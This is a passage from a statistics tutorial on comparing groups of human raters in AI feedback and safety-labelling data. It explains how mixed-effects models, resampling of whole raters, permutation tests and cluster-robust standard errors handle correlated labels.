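log-odds of "unsafe" = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>G<sub>i</sub> + u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>G<sub>i</sub>

To fit a binomial model in R, the analyst uses `glmer` instead of `lmer` and adds `family = binomial`, but keeps the right-hand side of the formula the same. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) is an early introduction for language researchers.

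The rater deviations are now on the log-odds scale. Suppose their standard deviation is 1 and an average rater has a 20% chance of calling a certain conversation unsafe. A rater one standard deviation harsher than average then has a chance of about 40%, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient has a chance of about 8%.

The group coefficient also has a slightly different meaning in a mixed model. A β<sub>1</sub> of 0.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.65 between raters from the two groups who judge the same item and are equally harsh relative to their own group. The odds ratio in pooled data is closer to 1, because pooling mixes harsh and lenient raters and mild and severe items. It would be about 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1 for raters and 1.5 for items. The coefficient may therefore grow when an analyst switches from a label-level logistic regression to a mixed one on the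 same data.

Ratings from 1 to 5 fall between these two cases. The linear model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be wrong for toxicity. An ordinal model drops that assumption. It places each judgement on an underlying continuous scale and estimates four cut-points that divide the scale into five labels:

log-odds of a label at or below *k* = c<sub>k</sub> − (β<sub>1</sub>G<sub>i</sub> + u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>G<sub>i</sub>)

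The R packages ordinal and brms both fit ordinal mixed-effects models with the same bar notation. The simplest version gives every rater the same cut-points, so it poorly fits a rater who uses only 1 and 5.

Pairwise preferences need a different layout, because a rater who chooses between two responses can't be harsh to both. They can, however, have a habit of choosing whichever response comes first. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether younger raters like longer responses more than older raters do. Let S<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the longer response comes first and −1 if it comes second. The model is then:

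log-odds of choosing the first response = α + a<sub>i</sub> + (β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>G<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>G<sub>i</sub>)S<sub>ij</sub>

The terms outside the brackets concern position: α is the average pull of the first response, and a<sub>i</sub> is how far rater *i* differs from that average. The terms inside the brackets concern length. The older group's taste for longer responses is β<sub>0</sub>, the difference between the groups is β<sub>1</sub>, and b<sub>i</sub> is the rater's personal taste. The last two terms let the appeal of the longer response, and the gap between the groups, vary from pair to pair. With `order` standing for S<sub>ij</sub>, the formula for `glmer` is:

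```r
chose_first ~ order + order:group + (1 + order | rater) + (0 + order + order:group | pair)
```

The 0 removes the pair's intercept, because only raters can have a position habit. The coefficient of interest is `order:group`, and its standard error depends on the number of raters and how much their personal tastes vary.

If the longer response always came first, S<sub>ij</sub> would always be 1, and the model couldn't separate a preference for longer responses from a preference for the first response. Researchers therefore need to randomise the order and record it. The same problem arises when language models answer instead of people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists position among the confounds that experimenters should control.

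### How many slopes to include

The number of possible random slopes grows quickly as a design adds conditions, and statisticians disagree about how many to include. Barr and colleagues recommend the *maximal* model, which contains every random slope the design allows, for testing hypotheses planned in advance.

Their evidence comes from simulated experiments in which 24 people respond to 12 or 24 items, with 100,000 datasets for each combination of settings. In one design, both people and items appear under both conditions, as when two chatbots answer the same prompts and every rater judges some answers from each. With no real difference between the conditions, models with random intercepts but no random slopes gave a significant result in 44% of datasets with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. The rate for maximal models was about 6%.

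In their other design, each person sees both conditions but each item belongs to only one. If people and items swap places, this becomes a comparison of rater groups, with 12 or 24 raters split between two groups who all judge the same 24 conversations. The results look like this when relabelled in that way:

| Analysis | False positives, 12 raters | False positives, 24 raters | Corrected power, 12 raters | Corrected power, 24 raters |
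|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages compared conversation by conversation, ignoring raters | 42% | 34% | 13% | 21% |
| Random intercepts for raters and items | 10% | 11% | 22% | 31% |
| The same, plus a group slope over items | 7% | 6% | 22% | 34% |

*Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference, and the corrected power figures are calculated with a stricter threshold for any method that produces too many false positives. The rater intercept removes most of the excess false positives. Adding the item slope removes most of the rest without reducing corrected power.

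The opposing view is that maximal models are often too complex for the data to support. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reanalysed an experiment by Kronmüller and Barr in which 56 people responded to 32 items under eight combinations of conditions. The maximal model has 72 parameters for the random effects alone. `lmer` took 39,004 iterations to fit it and produced estimates that looked reasonable, but closer inspection showed that the data supported far fewer dimensions of variation. Bates and colleagues cut the 16 variances to three, without a significant loss of fit in the final round of cuts. The conclusions about the experimental conditions were the same in every version, so the example shows that the maximal model was needlessly complicated, but not that the complexity harmed the fixed-effect estimates.

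Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, tested for that harm in a simulation in which 50 people responded to 20 items under each of two conditions. The real difference between the conditions was either zero or 25 milliseconds, and the slopes were chosen to be hard to detect with that much data. When there were no slopes, power fell as models became more complex, and they call the loss from fitting a maximal model significant. They recommend starting with the maximal model and removing terms as long as the fit doesn't become significantly worse, with a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05 so that terms aren't dropped too readily.

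Leaving out random slopes can inflate the false-positive rate even when the slopes vary little. If the effect in this set-up has a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds across people and the same across items, the formulas above imply that a model without random slopes would have a false-positive rate of about 20%.

Part of the disagreement comes from the assumptions behind the simulations. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variances from the same range as the residual variance, so leaving slopes out usually caused serious errors. They also tested the case with no slope variation. There, the maximal model lost a little power when both people and items appeared under both conditions, and almost none when each item belonged to one condition. The second design corresponds to a comparison between groups of raters.

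For two rater groups, the dispute therefore concerns a single slope, and the maximal model has only five random-effects parameters, counting the residual. Including the slope is a safeguard that adds few parameters. More groups make the maximal model harder to use, since a full set of slopes for the eight regions of D3CODE would require 36 variances and correlations for the comments alone. A simpler option is `(1 | item) + (1 | item:region)`, which gives each comment a separate deviation in each region and requires only two variances.

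The simulations all used continuous outcomes. Barr and colleagues warn that maximal models are harder to fit to yes-or-no data, where each label carries less information, and that removing terms may be easier to justify there. Whichever model researchers choose, they need to report its random-effect terms, because "random effects for raters and items" could describe either of the last two rows of the table. When Barr and colleagues surveyed one language journal, six of the 20 articles that used mixed-effects models did not describe the random effects at all.

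### When the fit fails or a variance is zero

Bates and colleagues argue that when the software fails to converge on a stable solution, the model usually has more parameters than the data can support. The algorithm is rarely the cause, and switching to Bayesian estimation with vague priors doesn't solve the problem.

When a model fails to converge, Barr and colleagues suggest first checking for mistakes in the data or the formula, and for raters or items with very few labels. If that doesn't help, they suggest dropping the correlations between intercepts and slopes, which made almost no difference to false positives in their simulations. They advise against dropping the slope for the effect under study just to get the model to converge.

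A model can also converge with a variance estimate of exactly zero. With balanced data, this happens to the rater variance when the raters' averages vary less than residual noise alone would predict. The variance formula gives a negative number, and the software reports zero. The standard error for the group coefficient is then about the same as if every label were independent, even though the model includes a term for raters.

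With few raters, the estimated rater variance can easily be zero by chance. Suppose two groups of three raters judge the same ten items, and the intraclass correlation after removing item differences is 0.1. The estimated rater variance will be zero in about a quarter of such studies, although the true design effect is 1.9. Bates and colleagues stress that failing to detect a variance doesn't prove it is absent. Here a t-test on the six rater averages is safer, because its threshold accounts for there being only six raters.

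### Small samples and unusual raters

Even when the fit succeeds, the false-positive rate depends on how the analyst tests the group coefficient. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error and comparing the result with the usual 1.96 assumes that the variances are known exactly. In the simulation with 12 relabelled raters, the maximal model's false-positive rate was 8.6% with this shortcut and 7.0% with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the model's fit with and without the group coefficient.

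Two standard corrections use a t-distribution instead. The Satterthwaite method sets its degrees of freedom to:

degrees of freedom = 2V² / (variance of V)

V is the estimated variance of the group coefficient. The less certain V is, the fewer degrees of freedom the test has. In the balanced example with 20 raters and no item slope, V is proportional to the variance of the rater averages, and the formula gives 18 degrees of freedom, the same as in the t-test on those averages. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.10. With three raters per group, the test has four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.78.

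The Kenward-Roger method also enlarges the standard error to allow for uncertainty in the variances, so it is more cautious than the Satterthwaite method in small samples. The R package lmerTest offers both. They apply to linear models, so analysts with yes-or-no labels usually use likelihood-ratio tests or simulate new data from the fitted model.

The assumption that rater effects are normally distributed is harder to check. Real raters may include a few people who call everything safe, or two camps with different ideas of what "unsafe" means. Barr and colleagues tested their methods only on data that met the assumption. In a linear model with many raters per group, violating it has little effect on the group coefficient, because an average over many raters is close to normally distributed even if the individual rater effects are not. With ten raters per group, one extreme rater can shift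 the estimated difference between groups and inflate the rater variance. Plotting the estimated rater deviations will usually reveal such a rater. A Bayesian model can replace the normal distribution with one that allows for occasional outliers.

### Variance components from recommendation dialogues

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) shows what the crossed model can add to feedback data, and how much depends on what researchers report. The researchers recruited 124 raters to judge 200 written dialogues in which one person recommends films to another, and kept the work of 117. Each of these raters scored nine of the dialogues, plus a nonsensical one as a check, on 18 qualities such as accuracy and rapport, using a five-point scale. Without the check, that gives 1,053 ratings of each quality.

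The researchers fitted a model with random intercepts for dialogues and raters. The share of variance due to differences between dialogues was largest for accuracy and satisfaction, at 30%, and smallest for humanness, at 12%. The remaining 70% to 88% of the variance in a single rating came from the rater or the residual. Averaging over about five raters raises the dialogue share to 69% for accuracy but only to 41% for humanness.

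Müller and colleagues also fitted a model without a term for raters, and for 17 of the 18 qualities the dialogue share came out as zero. They conclude that differences in raters' harshness had hidden the differences between dialogues. This explanation is doubtful, and the zeros look more like a problem with fitting the model. Leaving out the rater term moves the rater variance into the residual but leaves the total about the same, so the share for accuracy should have stayed near 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha, which also makes no allowance for harsh and lenient raters, was 0.28 for accuracy.

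The paper doesn't report the rater and residual variances separately, and a comparison of rater groups would depend on that split. With nine labels per person, the design effect would be 1.8 if raters accounted for a tenth of the non-dialogue variance in accuracy, and 5 if they accounted for half. Lin's checklist for studies of language models includes reporting both the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, and the same two figures for raters would let readers calculate the design effect here.

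## The case for resampling whole raters

A mixed-effects model requires the analyst to choose which random slopes to include and to assume a distribution for the raters, usually a normal one with the same spread in both groups. Researchers who resample whole raters avoid both steps. They treat all of one person's labels as a single unit and measure uncertainty by how much the result depends on which people took part. This works however one person's labels are related, whether the rater is harsh throughout, becomes harsher when tired, or is harsh only about jokes. The main remaining assumption is that different raters judge independently.

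### One average per rater

The simplest procedure involves no resampling:

1. Average each rater's labels, so that each person contributes one number.
2. Compare the two groups' numbers with an ordinary two-sample t-test. (Welch's version allows the groups to differ in spread.)

In the running example, where ten younger and ten older raters judge the same 100 conversations, this test gave a standard error of 0.148 and a p-value of about 0.19.

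The mixed model gives the same standard error. With *n* raters per group, *m* labels each and a variance of s² among the rater averages, putting the REML estimate of the rater variance into the model's formula for the variance of the gap gives:

2(s² − σ²<sub>ε</sub>/m)/n + 2σ²<sub>ε</sub>/(nm) = 2s²/n

The residual variance drops out and leaves the t-test's formula. The two methods agree exactly if the data are balanced, the model has no item slope and the estimated rater variance is above zero.

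If raters judged different items, the analyst should first subtract from each label the midpoint between the two groups' averages for that item. Subtracting the plain average of all the item's labels would remove part of the difference between the groups whenever one group supplied most of the labels for some items and few for others.

### Redrawing raters

The *bootstrap* uses the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. To compare two rater groups:

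1. From the ten younger raters, draw ten with replacement, so that some people come up twice or more and others not at all. Take each person with all their labels.
2. Do the same for the older raters.
3. Recompute the gap between the groups.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the recomputed gaps as the standard error, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them as a confidence interval.

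The standard error depends heavily on what the analyst redraws. In *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, McCullagh derived the variances that six resampling schemes produce when observations come in blocks. With each rater as a block, his formulas imply a typical standard error of 0.140 in the running example when the analyst redraws whole raters. Redrawing single labels regardless of rater repeats the mistake of treating every label as independent, and gives 0.044. Keeping the same ten raters and redrawing only the labels within each one gives 0.042.

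A fourth option is to redraw raters and then redraw labels within each one. This gives 0.146, which looks better than 0.140 only because two errors nearly cancel. Redrawing whole raters makes the variance too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, or 0.9 with ten raters per group. Redrawing labels as well counts the residual noise twice, which would roughly double the variance if raters didn't differ. McCullagh considered redrawing both inferior to redrawing whole blocks.

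When the data are partly crossed, resampling whole raters makes the standard error of the gap between groups too large, unless the analyst has already subtracted the item averages. Suppose three Brazilian and three Japanese raters judged the same comment. A resample might include five Brazilian labels for that comment, counting repeats, and one Japanese label, so the comment's severity no longer cancels out of the gap.

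### Redrawing raters and items

Redrawing only raters has the same limitation as a mixed model without the item slope, because the result applies only to the items in the dataset. An analyst who wants to generalise to other conversations can redraw both:

1. Redraw raters within each group, as before.
2. Separately, draw 100 conversations with replacement from the original 100, and use the same draw for both groups.
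3. Fill the new grid with the original labels. A label enters six times if its rater came up twice and its conversation three times. Empty cells stay empty.
4. Recompute the gap, repeat, and use the spread of the gaps as before.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied this method for large, patchy datasets such as film ratings. The table below shows how it performs in the running example if the gap between the groups also varies from conversation to conversation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The figures are the average variances that each method would produce:

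| Source of variance in the gap | True value | Redrawing raters | Redrawing raters and items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between raters | 0.0200 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| Gap varies between conversations | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Residual | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 0.0243 | 0.0196 | 0.0255 |
| Standard error | 0.156 | 0.140 | 0.160 |

The two-way bootstrap nearly triples the residual part of the variance. Refining the method cannot entirely remove errors of this kind. McCullagh proved that no ordinary bootstrap gives a consistent estimate of the variance for crossed data, meaning one that settles on the right value as the grid grows.

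His proof concerns the simplest possible case, the overall average of a complete grid of R raters and C items. Only one estimate of its variance is unbiased, quadratic in the data and indifferent to the order of the rows and columns:

estimated variance = (MS<sub>rater</sub> + MS<sub>item</sub> − MS<sub>residual</sub>) / (RC)

The first two mean squares measure how much the rater averages and item averages vary, and the third measures the residual noise. This noise inflates both of the first two, so the formula subtracts it once. In some datasets the subtraction makes the estimate negative. A bootstrap variance is an average of squared deviations and can't be negative, so no bootstrap can reproduce this formula. McCullagh showed that every consistent estimate of the same general type is also negative in some datasets.

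The result covers any scheme whose draws don't depend on the labels. McCullagh thought it very unlikely that a data-dependent scheme of the kind he sketched would do better, but he couldn't prove it.

In practice the limit matters less than it sounds. Let N be the number of labels. Let ν<sub>rater</sub> be the average, over all labels, of how many labels came from the same rater, and let ν<sub>item</sub> be the corresponding figure for items. Owen showed that the variance of an overall average, and the two bootstrap estimates of it, are approximately:

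true variance = (ν<sub>rater</sub>σ²<sub>rater</sub> + ν<sub>item</sub>σ²<sub>item</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>) / N

redrawing labels = (σ²<sub>rater</sub> + σ²<sub>item</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>) / N

redrawing raters and items = [(ν<sub>rater</sub> + 2)σ²<sub>rater</sub> + (ν<sub>item</sub> + 2)σ²<sub>item</sub> + 3σ²<sub>ε</sub>] / N

In a set of 100 million film ratings from Netflix, ν is about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. The two-way method adds 2 to these numbers, which barely changes them, whereas redrawing labels replaces them with 1. Owen and Eckles (2012) point out in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* that the two-way method overstates the variance by a factor of at most three, while redrawing labels could understate it by a factor of up to 56,200.

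Feedback datasets have fewer labels per person, which makes the overestimate of the standard error more noticeable. With 36 labels per rater, about the average in D3CODE, and rater and residual variances of 0.1 and 0.9, the formulas give a standard error about 20% too large if item differences have no effect. An overestimate could hide a real difference between groups, but it won't make one appear where none exists.

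Owen's result also holds when every rater and every item has its own variance, which a standard mixed model doesn't allow for. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) later proved that the method gives valid inferences in large samples, for averages and for many other statistics. According to that paper, earlier work had studied only the sample mean and particular models.

For very large datasets, Owen and Eckles use random weights instead of drawing samples. Each rater and each item gets a random weight, such as 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a label's weight is the product of its rater's and its item's weights. They used this method to compare the length of comments by British and American Facebook users, allowing for repeated commenters, sharers and web addresses. British users wrote longer comments on mobile devices and shorter ones on the standard website. Both differences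 were small but statistically significant.

### Reshuffling group membership

A *permutation test* shows how large a gap would arise if group membership had nothing to do with the labels:

1. Compute the observed gap.
2. Shuffle the group memberships among the 20 raters, keeping ten in each group. Every rater keeps all their own labels.
3. Recompute the gap.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
5. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, in which the gap is at least as large as the observed gap in either direction.

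There are 184,756 ways to split 20 raters into two groups of ten. In the running example, the p-value would usually be close to the t-test's 0.19.

Good explains in *Extensions Of The Concept Of Exchangeability And Their Applications* that such tests give exact p-values if the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Whole raters meet this condition if the two populations don't differ and the design treats everyone alike. Single labels don't, because moving a label to another rater separates it from related judgements by the same person. An analyst who shuffles group membership label by label therefore gets the same false-positive rate, about 55%, as one who treats each label as an independent observation.

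The null hypothesis is that the groups are exchangeable, which is stricter than having equal averages. Two populations with the same average but different spreads aren't exchangeable, and the test can give misleading results if the groups also differ in size. If raters worked in batches, the analyst should shuffle only among raters who judged the same batch, so that each arrangement preserves the design.

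### What GRASP shuffles

Permutation tests work with any statistic, including ones that have no convenient formula for a standard error. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, use this to study agreement instead of average harshness. They measure how much the members of a group agree with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha, and how much they agree with everyone else, using a similar coefficient for pairs of raters from different groups. Dividing the first by the second gives the *group association index*:

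group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with outsiders

A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a value well above 1 suggests that they share a perspective outsiders lack.

To test an index, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle demographic profiles among raters, while the labels stay with the raters who gave them. Each profile moves as a whole, so a young Latina woman's age, ethnicity and gender all pass to the same person. The rater is the right unit to shuffle because this preserves the links among each rater's labels and among each item's labels.

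In DICES-350, no age group or gender had a significant index by itself. The index was significant for Latine raters (1.14) and for several combinations of ethnicity and gender, ranging from 0.54 for Asian women to 1.26 for white men. Only the result for the nine white men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out combinations of age and ethnicity because some of those groups were too small. In D3CODE, which they call D3, the indices for North America (1.31), sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and Western Europe (1.22) remained significant after the correction.

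The published definition of the p-value counts only shuffles on the same side of the median as the observed value. If group membership makes no difference, about 10% of groups will therefore be significant at the 0.05 threshold, 5% on each side. In DICES-350, six of the 20 single and combined groups had a significant index before correction, compared with about two expected by chance.

The shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and every trait at once. A significant index for women in Western Europe therefore doesn't show that gender matters there, since region alone could produce it. Shuffling gender only among Western European raters would test whether gender matters. The published procedure also shuffles profiles across the whole D3CODE dataset, even though the raters worked in batches, each sharing the same 35 comments. Every comment in the real data has at least three raters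 from each region, but after shuffling, a comment may have none from some regions.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

Economists usually handle repeated measurements with a formula instead of resampling. They fit an ordinary regression to all the labels and then correct its standard errors. For a comparison of two groups, the one-way version works like this:

1. Regress the labels on group membership, as if every label were independent. The coefficient is the gap.
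2. For each label, compute the residual, which here is the label minus its group's average.
3. Add up each rater's residuals and square the total.
4. In each group, add the squared totals and divide by the square of the group's number of labels. The sum of the two results is the variance of the gap.
5. Multiply by a small correction, roughly G/(G − 1) for G raters in all.

Positive and negative residuals mostly cancel in a rater's total if the labels are independent, but if the rater is harsh throughout, the residuals add up and the squared total is large. The formula therefore accounts for any pattern of similarity within a rater without modeling it.

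Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, extended the method to two overlapping sets of clusters, such as raters and items. The journal version, *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering* (2011), has more than 1,400 citations. The recipe needs only software for the one-way version:

1. Compute the variance with labels clustered by rater.
2. Compute it again with labels clustered by item.
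3. Compute it a third time with labels clustered by the combination of rater and item. If nobody judged an item twice, every label is its own cluster.
4. Add the first two variances and subtract the third.

The subtraction is necessary because the first two steps both count each label's own noise. McCullagh's formula subtracts for the same reason and has the same drawback, which is that the result is sometimes negative. Cameron and colleagues found negative results mainly with very few clusters and data that didn't need two-way clustering. When the result is negative, they suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors.

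Chiang and Sasaki (2023), in *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors*, note that thousands of papers have reported these standard errors, although averages of two-way data don't always follow a normal curve. They prove that the usual inferences are still valid in large samples under mild conditions. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, warn that two-way tests often perform poorly in samples of realistic size. They recommend computing the two-way and both one-way standard errors with a *jackknife*, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes, and then using the largest of the three. The usual threshold comes from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of raters or items, whichever is smaller.

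The jackknife also helps in the one-way case. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) shows in simulations that the jackknife can be much more reliable than standard methods when clusters are few or very unequal in size, as they are when a few raters supply most of the labels.

For the original running example, without variation in the gap between conversations, the methods typically give these standard errors:

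| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Counting labels | 0.045 |
| Bootstrap of whole raters | 0.140 |
| Cluster-robust, by rater | 0.144 |
| t-test on rater averages | 0.148 |
| Mixed-effects model (REML) | 0.148 |
| Jackknife, leaving out one rater at a time | 0.152 |

The methods that respect raters differ from each other by less than 10%.

### Tracking raters in model comparisons

Pandita and colleagues measured how much it matters in practice whether resampling keeps track of raters. They wanted to know how many labels a test needs to tell a good AI model from a slightly worse one, and compared three ways of drawing the labels:

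- **S1** draws items, then draws one set of raters and uses it for every item. This is the two-way bootstrap, except that the new grid can have a different size from the original.
- **S2** draws items, then draws a separate set of raters for each item from those who judged it. This breaks the link between one person's labels on different items.
- **S3** draws batches, then items within each batch, and then one set of raters per batch.

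The simulation uses sets of labels in place of real AI models. For each run, the researchers drew a set of human labels as the reference. "Model A" was a second draw on the same items from the same pool of people. For "Model B", they made a similar draw and replaced 10% to 40% of the answers at random. A sound test should show that A matches the reference better than B. To see what chance would produce, they mixed the answers of A and B at random and scored them again. The p-value is the share of these mixed scores that exceed the real ones.

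They ran this 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with total budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and from 1 to 100 labels per item. They used eight metrics to measure how well a model matched the reference. For accuracy, they took the most common label for each item and counted how often the model and the reference agreed.

In DICES-350, with 30% of model B's answers randomised and a budget of 5,000 labels at 40 per item, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 under S1 and 0.019 under S2. Ignoring the link between a rater's labels, as S2 does, thus cut the p-value by more than half. With 20% of the answers randomised, S2 reached significance at 25,000 labels, while S1 didn't reach it even at 50,000.

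The Stanford toxicity data came in batches of 20 comments, so the researchers compared S2 with S3. With 30% of answers randomised, the budget needed for a significant result rose from 500 labels under S2 to 2,500 under S3 for accuracy and three other metrics, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more. The fivefold increase is imprecise because the researchers tried only nine budgets. S2 reached significance somewhere between 250 and 500 labels, and S3 between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true ratio could be anywhere between 2 and 10. S3 also draws whole batches of comments, so raters may not account for all of the increase. D3CODE, whose raters overlap only partly, was tested only under S2, so it offers no comparison.

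Pandita and colleagues also cut DICES-350 down to five raters, and its p-values then followed much the same pattern as those from the toxicity data, where five people judged each comment. Drawing 40 raters from a pool of five only repeats the same five people, and the researchers acknowledge that oversampling small pools is a poor substitute for collecting more labels.

The study compares models and leaves comparisons between rater groups to future work. Ignoring raters could be a bigger problem for group comparisons, because a rater's harshness largely cancels out of the difference between models but not out of the difference between groups.

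### Resampling or a mixed model?

Missing labels slightly favour the mixed model, because its item term automatically adjusts for which items each rater received. An analyst who compares raw averages has to make that adjustment separately, because resampling only provides a standard error and doesn't correct a biased estimate. In Owen's film data, for example, ratings made on Sundays were about 0.02 points higher than those made on Tuesdays, a gap about eight times its bootstrap standard deviation. But the films people rated on Sundays were also slightly more popular, and that alone would produce a gap of about 0.016 points.

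Neither method solves the harder problem of raters who skip an item because of how they would have judged it. Owen notes that most people rate only films they have seen, which tend to be ones they expected to like. If the raters most upset by a comment are the most likely to skip it, both methods will understate how offensive the comment is.

With small groups, the t-test on rater averages is the safest of the simple methods, since the bootstrap and the cluster-robust formula tend to give standard errors that are too small. The permutation test remains valid, but three raters per group allow only 20 arrangements, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.1. A mixed model has an advantage when a dataset has many small groups, such as 21 countries, because it estimates one rater variance from all of them. But if raters vary much more in some countries than in others, that shared estimate will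 be wrong for both kinds of country.

Resampling is easier to check than a mixed model because there are no convergence warnings to interpret. A bootstrap takes more computing than a t-test on rater averages, but it involves few decisions, and readers can check them if the researchers report what they redrew. "Bootstrapped confidence intervals" could mean that the researchers redrew raters, items, both or single labels, and in the running example that choice changes the standard error by a factor of three.

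Researchers can also combine the approaches by fitting a mixed model for the estimate and resampling whole raters for its standard error. This keeps the adjustment for items without relying on rater effects being normally distributed. It still assumes that raters are independent, which may be false if they share a vendor. Cameron and colleagues advise clustering at the highest level when one kind of cluster sits inside another. Here that means resampling whole vendors, but few datasets have enough vendors to do this.

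## Are the raters a sample, or the people of interest?

In the running example, the ten younger raters' labels are 0.2 higher on average than the ten older raters'. The standard error of 0.148 for that gap is correct if the twenty raters are meant to represent other people. An analyst who cares only about these twenty raters, or only about the labels they gave, can justify a much smaller standard error.

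### Three claims from the same labels

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the younger group's labels in a training set are harsher than the older group's, and finds that they are harsher by 0.2. This claim needs no standard error because the developer has every label it concerns.

A wider claim is that these ten younger people would also be harsher than these ten older people on other conversations of the same kind. Each person's usual harshness is then part of what the developer wants to measure, so it no longer counts as error. The analyst estimates each rater's usual harshness and compares the averages of the two groups, and only the residual noise makes that comparison uncertain.

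The widest claim is about younger and older adults like those who took part, so it also matters that the researchers could have recruited other people.

| The claim concerns | What could have turned out differently | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 2,000 labels | Nothing | 0 |
| These 20 raters, on similar conversations | Residual noise | 0.042 |
| People like these raters | Residual noise and the choice of raters | 0.148 |

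An analyst who counts labels gets 0.045, which is nearly right for the middle row. This is probably the best defence of counting labels. The figure is wrong for a claim about people in general.

*Statistical models*, an online draft chapter on analysing language data, calls the two kinds of conclusion *narrow inference*, which treats the observed units as fixed, and *broad inference*, which treats them as random. Both are valid, but for different questions.

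There are also cases in between. Suppose a company employs 20 younger and 20 older safety reviewers, and ten from each group take part. If the claim is about all 40 reviewers, only those who did not take part are unknown. With *f* as the share of each group that took part, the variance of the gap is:

variance of the gap = 2(1 − f)σ²<sub>rater</sub>/n + 2σ²<sub>ε</sub>/(nm)

With *f* at one half, the standard error is 0.109. If all 40 reviewers took part, *n* would be 20, only residual noise would remain, and the standard error would fall to 0.030. If the ten crowdworkers in each group instead represent all the adults of a country, *f* is almost zero and the standard error returns to 0.148.

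Limiting conclusions to the raters who took part is reasonable when a small team's own judgement sets a company's policy, or when the aim is to audit the labels used to train a particular model. Most research on rater groups aims to generalise beyond the raters who took part.

### The replies to Clark

Psychologists debated the same question about words in the 1970s. Clark wanted experimenters to treat words as a random effect unless the experiment included every word in the population. He considered random sampling of the words secondary. By this rule, raters would count as a random effect in almost every feedback dataset.

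According to *Statistical models*, Wike and Church (1976) objected that the usual definition of a random factor does require random selection. They also argued that no statistical procedure can make the result of a single experiment general, because generality comes from other scientists repeating the work. They advised researchers to keep treating words as fixed.

Researchers studying adults in Brazil typically recruit people who signed up with a labelling platform, accepted the task and passed the attention checks. These raters aren't a random sample of the country, and including a random effect for rater can't make them one. But non-random recruitment is a poor reason to treat raters as fixed. An analyst who treats them as fixed and still writes about Brazilians in general is assuming that Brazilians don't differ in harshness. If people on a platform are more alike than the general public,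 even the larger standard error from a random-effects model is too small for a claim about the public.

The appeal to replication is a weaker argument. Meuffels and van den Bergh (2005), who reviewed Dutch experiments on language, regard it as shifting the burden of proof, because the researcher who makes a general claim has to support it and the replication may never happen. Their objection seems right for findings published as general, but it doesn't apply to a result presented as a description of one panel.

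Keith Smith took a middle position in *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). He thought it useful to ask whether an effect would still be convincing if the materials had been a sample. He held researchers responsible for defending the generality of their findings, "statistically where appropriate, logically always". Coleman later proposed that journals require both analyses. With raters this takes little extra work, since the same data give both standard errors.

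The later reply by Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, was mostly about design. They agreed that psychologists had misunderstood the problem, and showed that requiring significance in both a by-person and a by-word analysis produces too many false positives. They also argued that the right test depends on details such as *matching* (choosing similar words for each condition) and *counterbalancing* (showing each word in every condition, to different people). Schuurman (2011) condenses this advice for students into the rule that a by-person analysis is enough if the experimenter has matched or counterbalanced the words carefully.

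Counterbalancing works because an easy word helps both conditions equally. In feedback data, researchers can do the same by having each rater score both chatbots. They can't do this when comparing raters by age or country, because each rater belongs to only one of the groups being compared.

Researchers can match raters, for example by pairing each younger rater with an older one of the same gender and education. Matching helps only to the extent that gender and education predict harshness. If the harshness of paired raters had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error in the running example would fall from 0.148 to about 0.133. Researchers could also reduce the variation between raters by recruiting only university graduates, but the conclusion would then apply only to graduates. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* makes this objection to Raaijmakers and colleagues about restricting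 the pool of either people or materials.

In *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), Raaijmakers considered materials that make up their whole population, such as all the words of some rare type. He conceded that they violate the assumptions of the random-effects model, according to *Statistical models*. But he thought it safest to treat the items as random if a valid replication could use other items. A replication of a study on age and chatbot safety would almost certainly use other raters.

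### Which wordings make which claim

Under Meuffels and van den Bergh's *substitution test*, a factor is random if the researcher could replace one unit with another without changing the research problem. In a comparison of Brazil and Japan, raters are random because the researcher could replace one Brazilian rater with another, but countries are fixed because replacing Brazil with Peru would make it a different study.

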